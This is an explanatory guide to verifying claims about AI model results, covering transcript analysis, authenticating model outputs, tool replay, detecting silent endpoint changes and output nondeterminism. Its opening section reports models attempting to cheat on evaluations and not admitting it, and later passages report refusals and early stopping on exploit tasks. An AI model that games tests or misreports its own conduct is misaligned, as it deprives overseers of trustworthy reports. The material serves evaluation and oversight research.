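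Asking the model what it did is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, so the tool calls and their results are more reliable evidence. The claimant's summary isn't enough either. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an automated checker that found 83.3% of the known flaws in one benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with full transcripts. On a second benchmark, where only summaries of the transcripts were available, the benefit was inconsistent.

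Reading transcripts can also explain a failed re-run. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, in which one model refused roughly 30% of its tasks by using the tool meant for submitting answers. A scoring program would count those refusals as failures of ability. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service benchmark. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

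### Gaps in the transcripts of closed models

The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The model's transcripts can lack several things that influenced the result.

The most important thing a transcript may lack is the model's reasoning before each answer, which providers often withhold or condense. Even AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so an ordinary tester is unlikely to get it. Sometimes the model writes no reasoning at all. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions AISI classed as cheating.

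Chat websites may also add a hidden system prompt, and some store notes about the user from earlier conversations. If a mathematician had discussed a problem with the model for weeks, the model could already have some of their ideas at the start of a new conversation. The published messages would look the same either way, so the tester should ask whether this memory was on.

When the text of a long run outgrows what the model can take in at once, many scaffolds replace the early part with a summary, which the transcript may omit. A tester needs this summary as well as the original messages, because a mistake or a lucky simplification in it could have determined how the rest of the run went.

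### Testing whether the model wrote the text

A claimant could edit a transcript or put the wrong model's name on it. If the named model has open weights, which anyone can download and run, the tester can check whether that model plausibly generated the text.

A tester can check a transcript by running the recorded prompt and output through the model in a single pass and comparing each recorded token (a word or part of a word) with the model's prediction at that point. Each prediction is based on the recorded text, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. Generating the text again and comparing the two versions doesn't work well, because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change a token. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the next token is mostly the same across runs when the preceding text is the same, so the versions diverge mainly after the first token that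 differs.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turn this into a measurement. At each position the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. A common sampling method adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a tester who knows the seed can recreate them. The measure for a recorded token t is

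δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ).

The score δ is zero when the tester's copy picks the same token, and grows as the recorded token becomes less likely to be correct. The tester averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from genuine runs on different hardware. In genuine runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself almost perfectly.

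Claimants who used a chat website won't have the seed. The tester can still calculate how improbable the recorded tokens are on average, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needs about five to ten times as much text to detect some changes, such as compression. A forger can also defeat the method by adjusting the temperature of a different model until the average matches. At temperature zero, the model always picks its top-scoring token, so the tester doesn't need a seed.

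A good match means that the model could well have written this text after this prompt, but the claimant may still have chosen it from many attempts. If somebody deleted a hint from the transcript, the passage that depended on it should look improbable, though the main experiments in *DiFR* tested compressed models, wrong settings and software faults rather than deleted hints. The calculation also needs the complete text, including any reasoning before the answer.

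Outsiders can do none of this when the weights are closed, as they are for GPT-5.4 Pro, o3 and Claude Mythos Preview. In principle, the provider could supply a cryptographic proof that its model produced the output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for 2,000 tokens from a fairly small model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work by checking a random sample of a provider's answers, around 3,000 in its example. That could expose a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but it wouldn't authenticate one old conversation. For a closed model, the best practical evidence is confirmation from the provider's records, or a copy of the conversation on the provider's website, where the claimant can't rewrite the model's replies.

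### Replaying the tool results

A re-run can differ from the original because the tools return different results. For example, a web search may now find the claimant's announcement. The tester can avoid this by running the model live while the scaffold returns the recorded result of each tool call. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that using a live tool whose data has changed tests something different from using a frozen response, and that testers must specify which conditions they hold fixed.

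The record is limited because it contains results only for the calls made in the original run. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, interrupted software repair runs at 30% and 70% of their length, rebuilt the files, and continued with either the same model or a different one. After an early change of model, the next action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. On average, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference. Keeping the same model raised that share, but only to 27% for one model and 74% for the other, even at temperature zero.

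Strict replay therefore suits short runs with few possible tool calls. In a longer run, the tester can return the recorded result when the call is identical, use the live tool otherwise, and note where the two runs diverge. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that can mix recorded and live steps. The software stops if a run makes more or fewer calls to a recorded step than the original did, but it misses some changes in the order of calls. A recorded result can also be wrong for the new run if the tool depends on something outside the call, such as a clock or a database. Chawla and Koul tested the software on six small examples with simulated models, which do not show whether it can handle long runs.

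### Resuming from saved points

A transcript shows what happened in a run, but reading it is a poor way to judge which step mattered. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted 47 failed software repair runs from many points, with an average of 331 continuations per run, to measure how the chance of success changed. They also asked four AI judges to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers picked the step where the chance of success fell most. The chance of success didn't fall at all at 64 of the 95 marked steps that the team tested.

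Restarting is also useful for testing a claim about a rare success. Suppose a task has three stages, and the model's chances of completing them are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. A tester with a saved copy of the run at the end of each stage can try the stages separately.

| Part of the task | Chance of success | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success |
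|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Stage 2 | 0.2 | 14 |
| Stage 3 | 0.1 | 29 |
| Whole task | 0.01 | 299 |

The stage runs are also shorter. Estimating the rate takes more of them, but still less work than using complete runs. A hundred complete runs would have a 37% chance of producing no successes, and the standard error would be about 0.01, as large as the rate itself. If the tester instead ran stage 1 20 times, stage 2 30 times and stage 3 50 times, the standard error of the product of the three success rates would be about 0.006.

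The product covers only the recorded path. Suppose that half of all runs complete stage 1, but only one in ten of those has written down the idea that makes stage 2 possible. The saved run has the idea, since it went on to succeed, so resuming from it gives a success rate of 0.2 for stage 2. The average over all runs that complete stage 1 is 0.02, and the true chance for the whole task is 0.001, a tenth of the estimate. The estimate can also be too low, because the model might solve the task by a route that skips these stages.

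Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, discuss the same weakness in safety tests that start an agent from prepared states. Their method for limiting the risk assumes that the agent does no better from states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, and the tests do not check this. Resuming from many different runs is a partial remedy. The statistical method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also multiplies the probabilities of successive stages, but it carries a population of survivors from one stage to the next. A tester could imitate this by saving every run that completes stage 1, including those that later fail.

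A saved point must contain the files as well as the conversation. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, stores the entire file system along with the text the model had at that moment. If the claimant saved only a transcript, the tester has to rebuild the files by rerunning the recorded commands. Gonuguntla's rebuilt runs passed the checks in 707 of 708 cases, but Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94, because the others printed values that changed each time.

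*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) examined 71 failed runs in a simulated world of phone apps. Rerunning the recorded code reproduced the printed output, databases and test results in 42 cases. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches this removed were harmless differences in printed text. But in one case, two reconstructions passed every check and then stored different data after an identical request, because their random number generators were at different positions.

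Testers can also resume a run to measure how much a human helped. They start from just before a suspected hint, run the agent many times with the original message and many times with a neutral one, and compare the success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides software for this kind of experiment that can edit the conversation at a chosen step and run the agent forward repeatedly. Shah validated it on artificial examples with known causes. If the provider of a closed model withholds the earlier reasoning, the comparison is less exact because the resumed model has to continue without it.

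## Making sure the same model is being tested

Anyone who starts a new run, whether from the first prompt or from a saved point, assumes that the endpoint still serves the model the claimant used. The name in the request is weak evidence of this, because providers change models, and the hardware and software that run them, without changing the name. A safety filter can also stop a request before it reaches the model.

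### What a model name fixes

A snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, identifies one specific version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The shorter name gpt-4o is an *alias*, which the provider can switch to a newer version. If the claimant recorded only the alias, the tester needs the date of the run and the provider's record of which version the alias pointed to that day. The claimant's raw files may contain the exact version name, because many APIs return it with each answer.

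Even with a snapshot, the provider can change the machines that run the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for signs of change. Between June and December 2025, they found no signs of change at OpenAI's endpoint for gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but found one at a gpt-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They could not determine whether Microsoft had changed the model or the machines.

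The names of chat products identify models even less precisely. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them, so two people asking the same question could get answers from different models. The operator can also change the system prompt at any time. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

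The model's name doesn't include the effort level or temperature either. A tester should set both explicitly, since the defaults may differ between an app and the API, and then check that the endpoint applies them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 36 endpoints for two open-weight models on OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies. Six didn't apply the temperature setting. For two, according to their documentation, the company adds its own system prompt.

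Eight of the 36 served weights that were compressed to about four bits each. This compression, or *quantisation*, stores each weight less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run but changes some of its answers. The name of an open-weight model identifies a file, and each company decides how to run it, so a tester who uses a gateway should specify the company as well as the model. Downloading the file and running it locally removes most of this doubt, but not all. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. The program ignored the model name in a request if only one model was running.

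### Changes under an unchanged name

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes the company's first account, in which one fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing effect from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had already reported 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and its *Model output quality* (2025) later added Opus 3 to the affected models.

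The causes were a routing error that sent requests to wrongly configured servers, a configuration mistake that corrupted output, and a compiler fault on one type of chip. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were going wrong at the peak, yet the problem went undetected for weeks. In the postmortem that Willison quotes, Anthropic blamed the faults alone and denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. A tester has the same problem whether the change was deliberate or accidental. An agent that makes hundreds of requests in one run would have had many chances to reach a faulty server.

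The platform used to access the model also mattered. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the routing fix to 4 September on Anthropic's own service, 16 September on Google's Vertex AI and 18 September on Amazon's Bedrock. For two weeks, a tester on Bedrock could still have encountered a fault already fixed on Anthropic's service. Anyone interpreting a failed re-run should check the provider's incident page for faults on the dates of both the original and new runs.

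In January 2026 the cloud company Together AI went further and replaced whole models. Its public changelog shows that it redirected requests for DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model, on 29 January. Both old names contain a version number, but a tester who copied one exactly from the claimant's report could still have tested the wrong model.

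Chauvin and colleagues queried their 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at a steady rate, an endpoint would have about a one in five chance of changing within three months. The 2026 study, which used a different method and other endpoints, found persistent changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days.

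Asking the provider may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Safeguards and trusted access

A blocked request doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. This matters most for security claims, because a developer's safeguards are meant to stop the requests that a tester has to make. Some safeguards are filters that run alongside the model and block certain requests or answers, and developers also train the model itself to refuse some tasks. A provider may also pass a sensitive request to a less capable model, and the result can look like an ordinary failure. Checking the model name returned with each answer can reveal this, although the tester has to trust the provider to report it correctly.

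*Trusted-access programmes* let approved people do security research with the filters switched off. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used two of them, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, to measure what the models could do without interference from filters. The team included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks gives an agent a known software flaw, an input that triggers it, and two hours to build a working attack in a sealed test environment.

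OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks with trusted access, but every attempt failed with OpenAI's default filters and the default prompt. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent made any tool calls, and the other attempts never got past looking around. Someone who tried to reproduce a claim about GPT-5.5 from an ordinary account could therefore get zero successes even if the model was able to do the task.

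Trusted access doesn't remove refusals that the model learned in training. Wang and colleagues counted 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model. GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 54 tasks, so its refusals matter. A tester should count blocked requests, refusals and failed attempts separately. A tester who can't get approval for trusted access should report that safeguards prevented the test.

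The right level of access depends on the claim. For a claim about the model's ability, the filters should be off. But if the claim is that an ordinary customer got a dangerous result from the public endpoint, the test should include the filters, because a success under trusted access would not confirm the claim. The developer may also have tightened the filters in response to the claimant's report. In that case, a later block would show that the new safeguard works, but the original claim could still be true.

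### How to test for a change

A tester can look for a change by sending the same prompts at two different times, or to two endpoints, and comparing the answers:

1. Choose the prompts and fix every setting, including the system prompt, temperature, effort level and maximum length.
2. Send each prompt many times and save the answers. These are the reference.
3. Later, or at the other endpoint, send the same prompts the same number of times.
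4. Calculate one number for how much the two sets of answers differ.
5. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two sets and calculate the number again. Repeat this thousands of times.
6. Find the share of random splits that differ at least as much as the real sets did. This share is the *p-value*. Conclude that something changed if it is below a limit chosen beforehand, often 5%.

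Suppose an endpoint answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten in March and three times out of ten in June. Only about 2% of the ways to divide these 20 answers into two groups of ten give a difference at least this large, so a tester using a 5% threshold would conclude that the endpoint had changed. A single answer from each date could not have shown this.

The limit is also the *false-alarm rate*, the chance of reporting a change when there was none. It applies to each test, so an hourly check at 5% would raise more than one false alarm a day. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule for their hourly monitoring, reporting a change only when the difference passed a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

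The false-alarm rate can exceed the one the tester chose, because two computers running the same model may not produce quite the same distribution of answers. When Zhu and colleagues compared identical models on two types of graphics processor, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, their own test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and an older test in 8% to 14%. A tester should first try the procedure on two batches from the same endpoint, preferably collected on different days, and raise the threshold if the test reports a difference.

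### Methods and the data they need

The published methods differ mainly in what the tester needs for comparison.

| Method | From the endpoint | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Several answers to each prompt | Several answers from a local copy, another endpoint or an earlier date |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer to each of about 100 prompts | The model's weights, and about 100 local answers to each prompt |
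| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token, requested ten or more times | The same data from an earlier date or another endpoint |
| Border inputs | One word of output from each of about five prompts, repeated | About 50 earlier answers to each prompt |
| API-TAIL | One answer to each of about 200 prompts | The model's weights, and simulated answers from honest endpoints |

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced *model equality testing*, which follows the general procedure closely. It compares two collections of answers character by character and tests whether they could come from the same distribution. It works on ordinary text, but it can flag trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues found that it flagged a Hugging Face endpoint for Mistral-7B in every trial when the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged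 the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

Their own *rank-based uniformity test* uses the model's weights to score each answer by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were. For each prompt, the tester compares the endpoint's one answer with m answers from a local copy. If L of the local answers score lower and E score the same, the position of the endpoint's answer is

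r = (L + U·E) / m,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Values of r that bunch together over many prompts indicate a different model.

Zhu and colleagues measured the chance of detecting a substitute model, averaged over shares of substituted answers from zero to 100%. It was 86% to 90% when the substitute was the same model with a hidden system prompt designed to break its safety training. For copies compressed to four bits, it was 39% to 64%. For 8-bit copies of two of the three models, it was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. An endpoint that passes may therefore still be serving an 8-bit copy, though a copy this close to the original may also be close in ability.

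*Log-probability tracking* is far more sensitive. Some endpoints return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the likeliest tokens. The tester sends a single letter, "x", asks for one token of output, and repeats this. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two sets of answers, and n different tokens appear, the difference is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

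This works because a change to a model usually alters all its weights, which shifts the probabilities slightly even after a meaningless prompt. The text of an answer often stays the same because it shows only which tokens the model produced. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models and could detect even a single step of *fine-tuning*, or additional training, on one example. Their measure was larger for a comparison with an altered model than for one with the original about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities, which only 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned.

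The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues avoids this obstacle with *border inputs*, prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input can produce either of the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so only one of them still appears. To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The team found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints. On a benchmark of altered models, the method was nearly as sensitive as log-probability tracking.

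It is easy to take too few samples. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time even though nothing has changed, while ten will all be the same only 1 time in 512. Chauvin and colleagues took only three samples a day from each prompt, but they averaged over up to five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

*API-TAIL* addresses a different problem, a provider that answers only some requests with a cheaper model. The tester scores each answer with the claimed model's weights. At each token, s is its surprise (minus its log-probability), H is the average surprise for a token drawn from the model at that point, and σ² is the variance. The score for the whole answer is

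z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

Honest companies use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The tester therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers with z above 3. To decide how many such answers to allow, the tester runs a local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For 200 answers, the limit was between five and eight.

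Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of those the test never detected it, even with 400 requests. These experiments replaced at most a quarter of the answers, whereas a moved alias replaces all of them. The test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones, so a flag doesn't prove dishonesty.

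### When nobody recorded a reference

None of these methods can show that today's closed model is the one the claimant used unless somebody saved suitable data at the time. The rank-based test and API-TAIL need weights that the developer has not released. The other three can compare two endpoints today, but they will find no difference if both now serve the same altered model. An open-weight model is much easier to check because the tester can download the same file, although the company that hosted it for the claimant may have compressed it or added a system prompt.

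Without a reference, a tester may be able to use data from another group that was monitoring the endpoint, as Chauvin and colleagues were for part of 2025. The claimant's own runs may also work if there are enough of them. Heelan saved the results of 100 runs on the same input, so a tester could run it 100 more times and compare at least the length of the reports and how often o3 found no flaw. A single successful transcript is only one sample, and a very unusual one if success was rare.

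Claimants could easily prevent this problem. On the day of the runs, they could find five border inputs, collect 50 answers to each and save them with the transcripts. Chauvin and colleagues put the average cost of this step at less than half a cent per endpoint. Claimants could also save log-probabilities where the endpoint returns them.

Even a good reference covers only the kind of request it contains. If a provider sends security questions to a different model, a test with the letter "x" won't detect it. The first token may also stay the same when the provider changes something that only affects later parts of the answer, such as its length. Detecting a change also doesn't show what caused it or how much it matters. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how the endpoint displayed tokens, with the same probabilities as before.

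### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 many users complained that GPT-4 had got worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, appeared to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions and found that accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The versions were openly different, so this was not a silent change to a snapshot, but people disagreed about what the fall meant.

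The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, though neither can distinguish primes from non-primes. The fall could therefore come from a change in the model's default answer. A revised version of the paper used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell between the two model versions, from 84% to 51%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on the revised test, well below 84%, so the June version did perform worse on these prompts. But Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the model no longer following the instruction to reason step by step, so a different prompt might have restored the reasoning.

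The paper's programming test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. Anyone could delete the marks, and the test didn't measure whether the programs were correct.

If a re-run fails on a changed model, the tester should look at how the model failed. If it stopped early, answered in a new format or skipped its reasoning, the tester can adjust the prompt or the scoring and try again, and should report the adjusted runs separately. There is little reason to think the new version has lost the ability unless it still fails after a serious effort of this kind. Even then, the claim about the old version could be true.

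### Retired models and their successors

The original model is often no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) named 15 models tested between 30 May and 11 June 2026. Ten of them were gone from the endpoint by 17 August. The first group disappeared five days after testing ended and the second about a month later. One of the ten was gemma3:12b, whose weights Google has published, so testers could still run it elsewhere. They couldn't run a withdrawn closed model unless the developer restored access.

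By the time an outsider reads about a result, the model that produced it may be unavailable, leaving only a successor to test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 hand-picked studies and other records and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. Few of the records identified the exact system.

If the successor completes the task, then a model of that kind can do it, which makes the original report somewhat more believable. But newer models are usually stronger and, as with Heelan's post, may have been trained on the answer. Success by an older model that is still available would be better support, because the originally reported model could probably do at least as well.

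A successor model's failure is weak evidence against the claim, since newer models don't improve at everything. On ExploitGym, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks and the newer Opus 4.7 on seven. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging that the flaw couldn't be exploited. If Anthropic had retired Opus 4.6, someone checking its results with Opus 4.7 would have failed to reproduce at least eight of the 15 successes.

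Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested successor models on a larger scale. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect over time. They called a finding expired if the trend put the effect in September 2026 at a fifth of its original size or less. By this measure, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

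Most of the expired findings described failures rather than abilities. Older models miscounted letters, overlooked facts in the middle of long documents and abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them, and newer models mostly don't. These findings expired because models gained an ability, so the study is a better guide to how quickly claims that models *can't* do something go out of date than to how often reported abilities vanish. The trend also covers many developers' models, and a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some of them, so the study can't replace a test of the particular successor.

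Failing to reproduce a result on a newer model doesn't show that the original result was wrong. In 2023, when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works it cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation. This gives no reason to doubt the 55% figure for GPT-3.5.

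## Why identical prompts give different results, and how many runs are needed

Sending the same prompt again usually gives a different answer, even if the endpoint serves exactly the model the claimant used, so one failed run may be very weak evidence against the claim. To interpret a set of failures, a tester needs to know where the variation comes from and how many runs it would take to see a rare success.

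### Sources of variation

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the software turns the model's scores ℓᵢ for the possible tokens into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first token comes up 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.5, 88% of the time. At temperature zero there is no draw, so identical prompts ought to give identical answers. In practice they often don't.

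The reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for language models, keeps only two or three significant digits. The resulting differences in the scores are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

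*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes changes in the order of addition between runs to server load. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The lab's researchers rejected, for language models, a common explanation that Yuan and colleagues also give, which is that a graphics processor works on many parts of a sum at once and adds them in whatever order they finish. They pointed out that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gives exactly the same result every time.

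The researchers measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

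Both birthplaces are correct, but such differences can also change a score. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation", which understates the gap between the best and worst combinations. For the standard deviation to be that large, they must have differed by at least six of the 30 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero.

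The same model's score was much steadier on a set of 500 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.04 points in bfloat16, although more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point. Changes on individual problems largely cancel out in a long test, but not when someone tests a single problem, as is usual with a surprising claim. The study is *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, listed by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

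Long runs magnify small differences, because each new token depends on all the text before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds, at temperature zero and at each model's recommended temperature. They ran each setup ten times on 500 software repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten repeats of the same setup, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread.

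In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model had to add a method to a class called Paginator. Its first 93 tokens were the same both times. Then it wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

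Tools also add variation. A search engine may return different pages on different days, and a command that finishes on a fast machine may time out on a busy one. Providers also change their tools. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that on 18 May its web search tool began returning fuller data from US company filings. Since 7 October, the page-fetching tool in Anthropic's managed agent service has opened only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. An agent that once opened an address from memory would now get an error. Replaying recorded tool results avoids this variation, but only while the new run makes the same calls as the old one.

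### What a tester can control

A tester who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove most of the variation in its output. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a setting in vLLM, a program for running models, that makes the output independent of the batch. The setting also works at temperature 0.7 if the tester fixes the random seed. vLLM's developers still class it as beta and list the models they have tested. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, another program for running models.

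These methods are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test of an early version of its own method, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. The tester also has to use the same type of processor for every run, since *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that these methods can still give different results on different types. It proposes stricter arithmetic that gives identical results on all types. Using 32-bit numbers also reduces the differences, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles the memory and time needed.

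Testers have far less control when they use a model through a provider's API, and they have lost some of the control they once had. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed setting, along with a "fingerprint" that changed whenever OpenAI altered the system serving the model. OpenAI promised only a "best effort" at consistent outputs. In its demonstration, five requests with the same seed, temperature zero and the same fingerprint produced four different texts. Microsoft also warns in its documentation that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

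OpenAI has since withdrawn much of this. A user reported on its forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that the seed is deprecated in the older of two programming interfaces and missing from the newer one, called Responses. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through Responses. The guide also tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and Astra's reasoning can't be turned off. Developers have to remove requests for log-probabilities too, so testers can't track them to check whether Astra has changed. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature.

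The tester can still fix the prompt, the effort level, the tools and the maximum length. If the API allows a choice of temperature, the tester should use the claimant's. Setting it to zero to get steadier results can weaken the model. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both temperatures it was tested at.

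### Why exact repetition is the wrong goal

Getting the same text again is useful for finding a fault in a scaffold or testing whether a transcript is genuine, but it is weak evidence of ability. If a tester fixed every source of variation and got the claimant's solution back word for word, the computer would only have repeated one calculation, which would reproduce a lucky guess as reliably as a real insight. A different solution that passes the same check is better evidence, because the model had to solve the problem again. Yuan and colleagues also recommend sampling many answers, if resources allow, and reporting the average with error bars. For the model whose accuracy had varied most, sampling 64 answers per problem instead of 16 cut the standard deviation between hardware setups from 1.7 points to 0.4.

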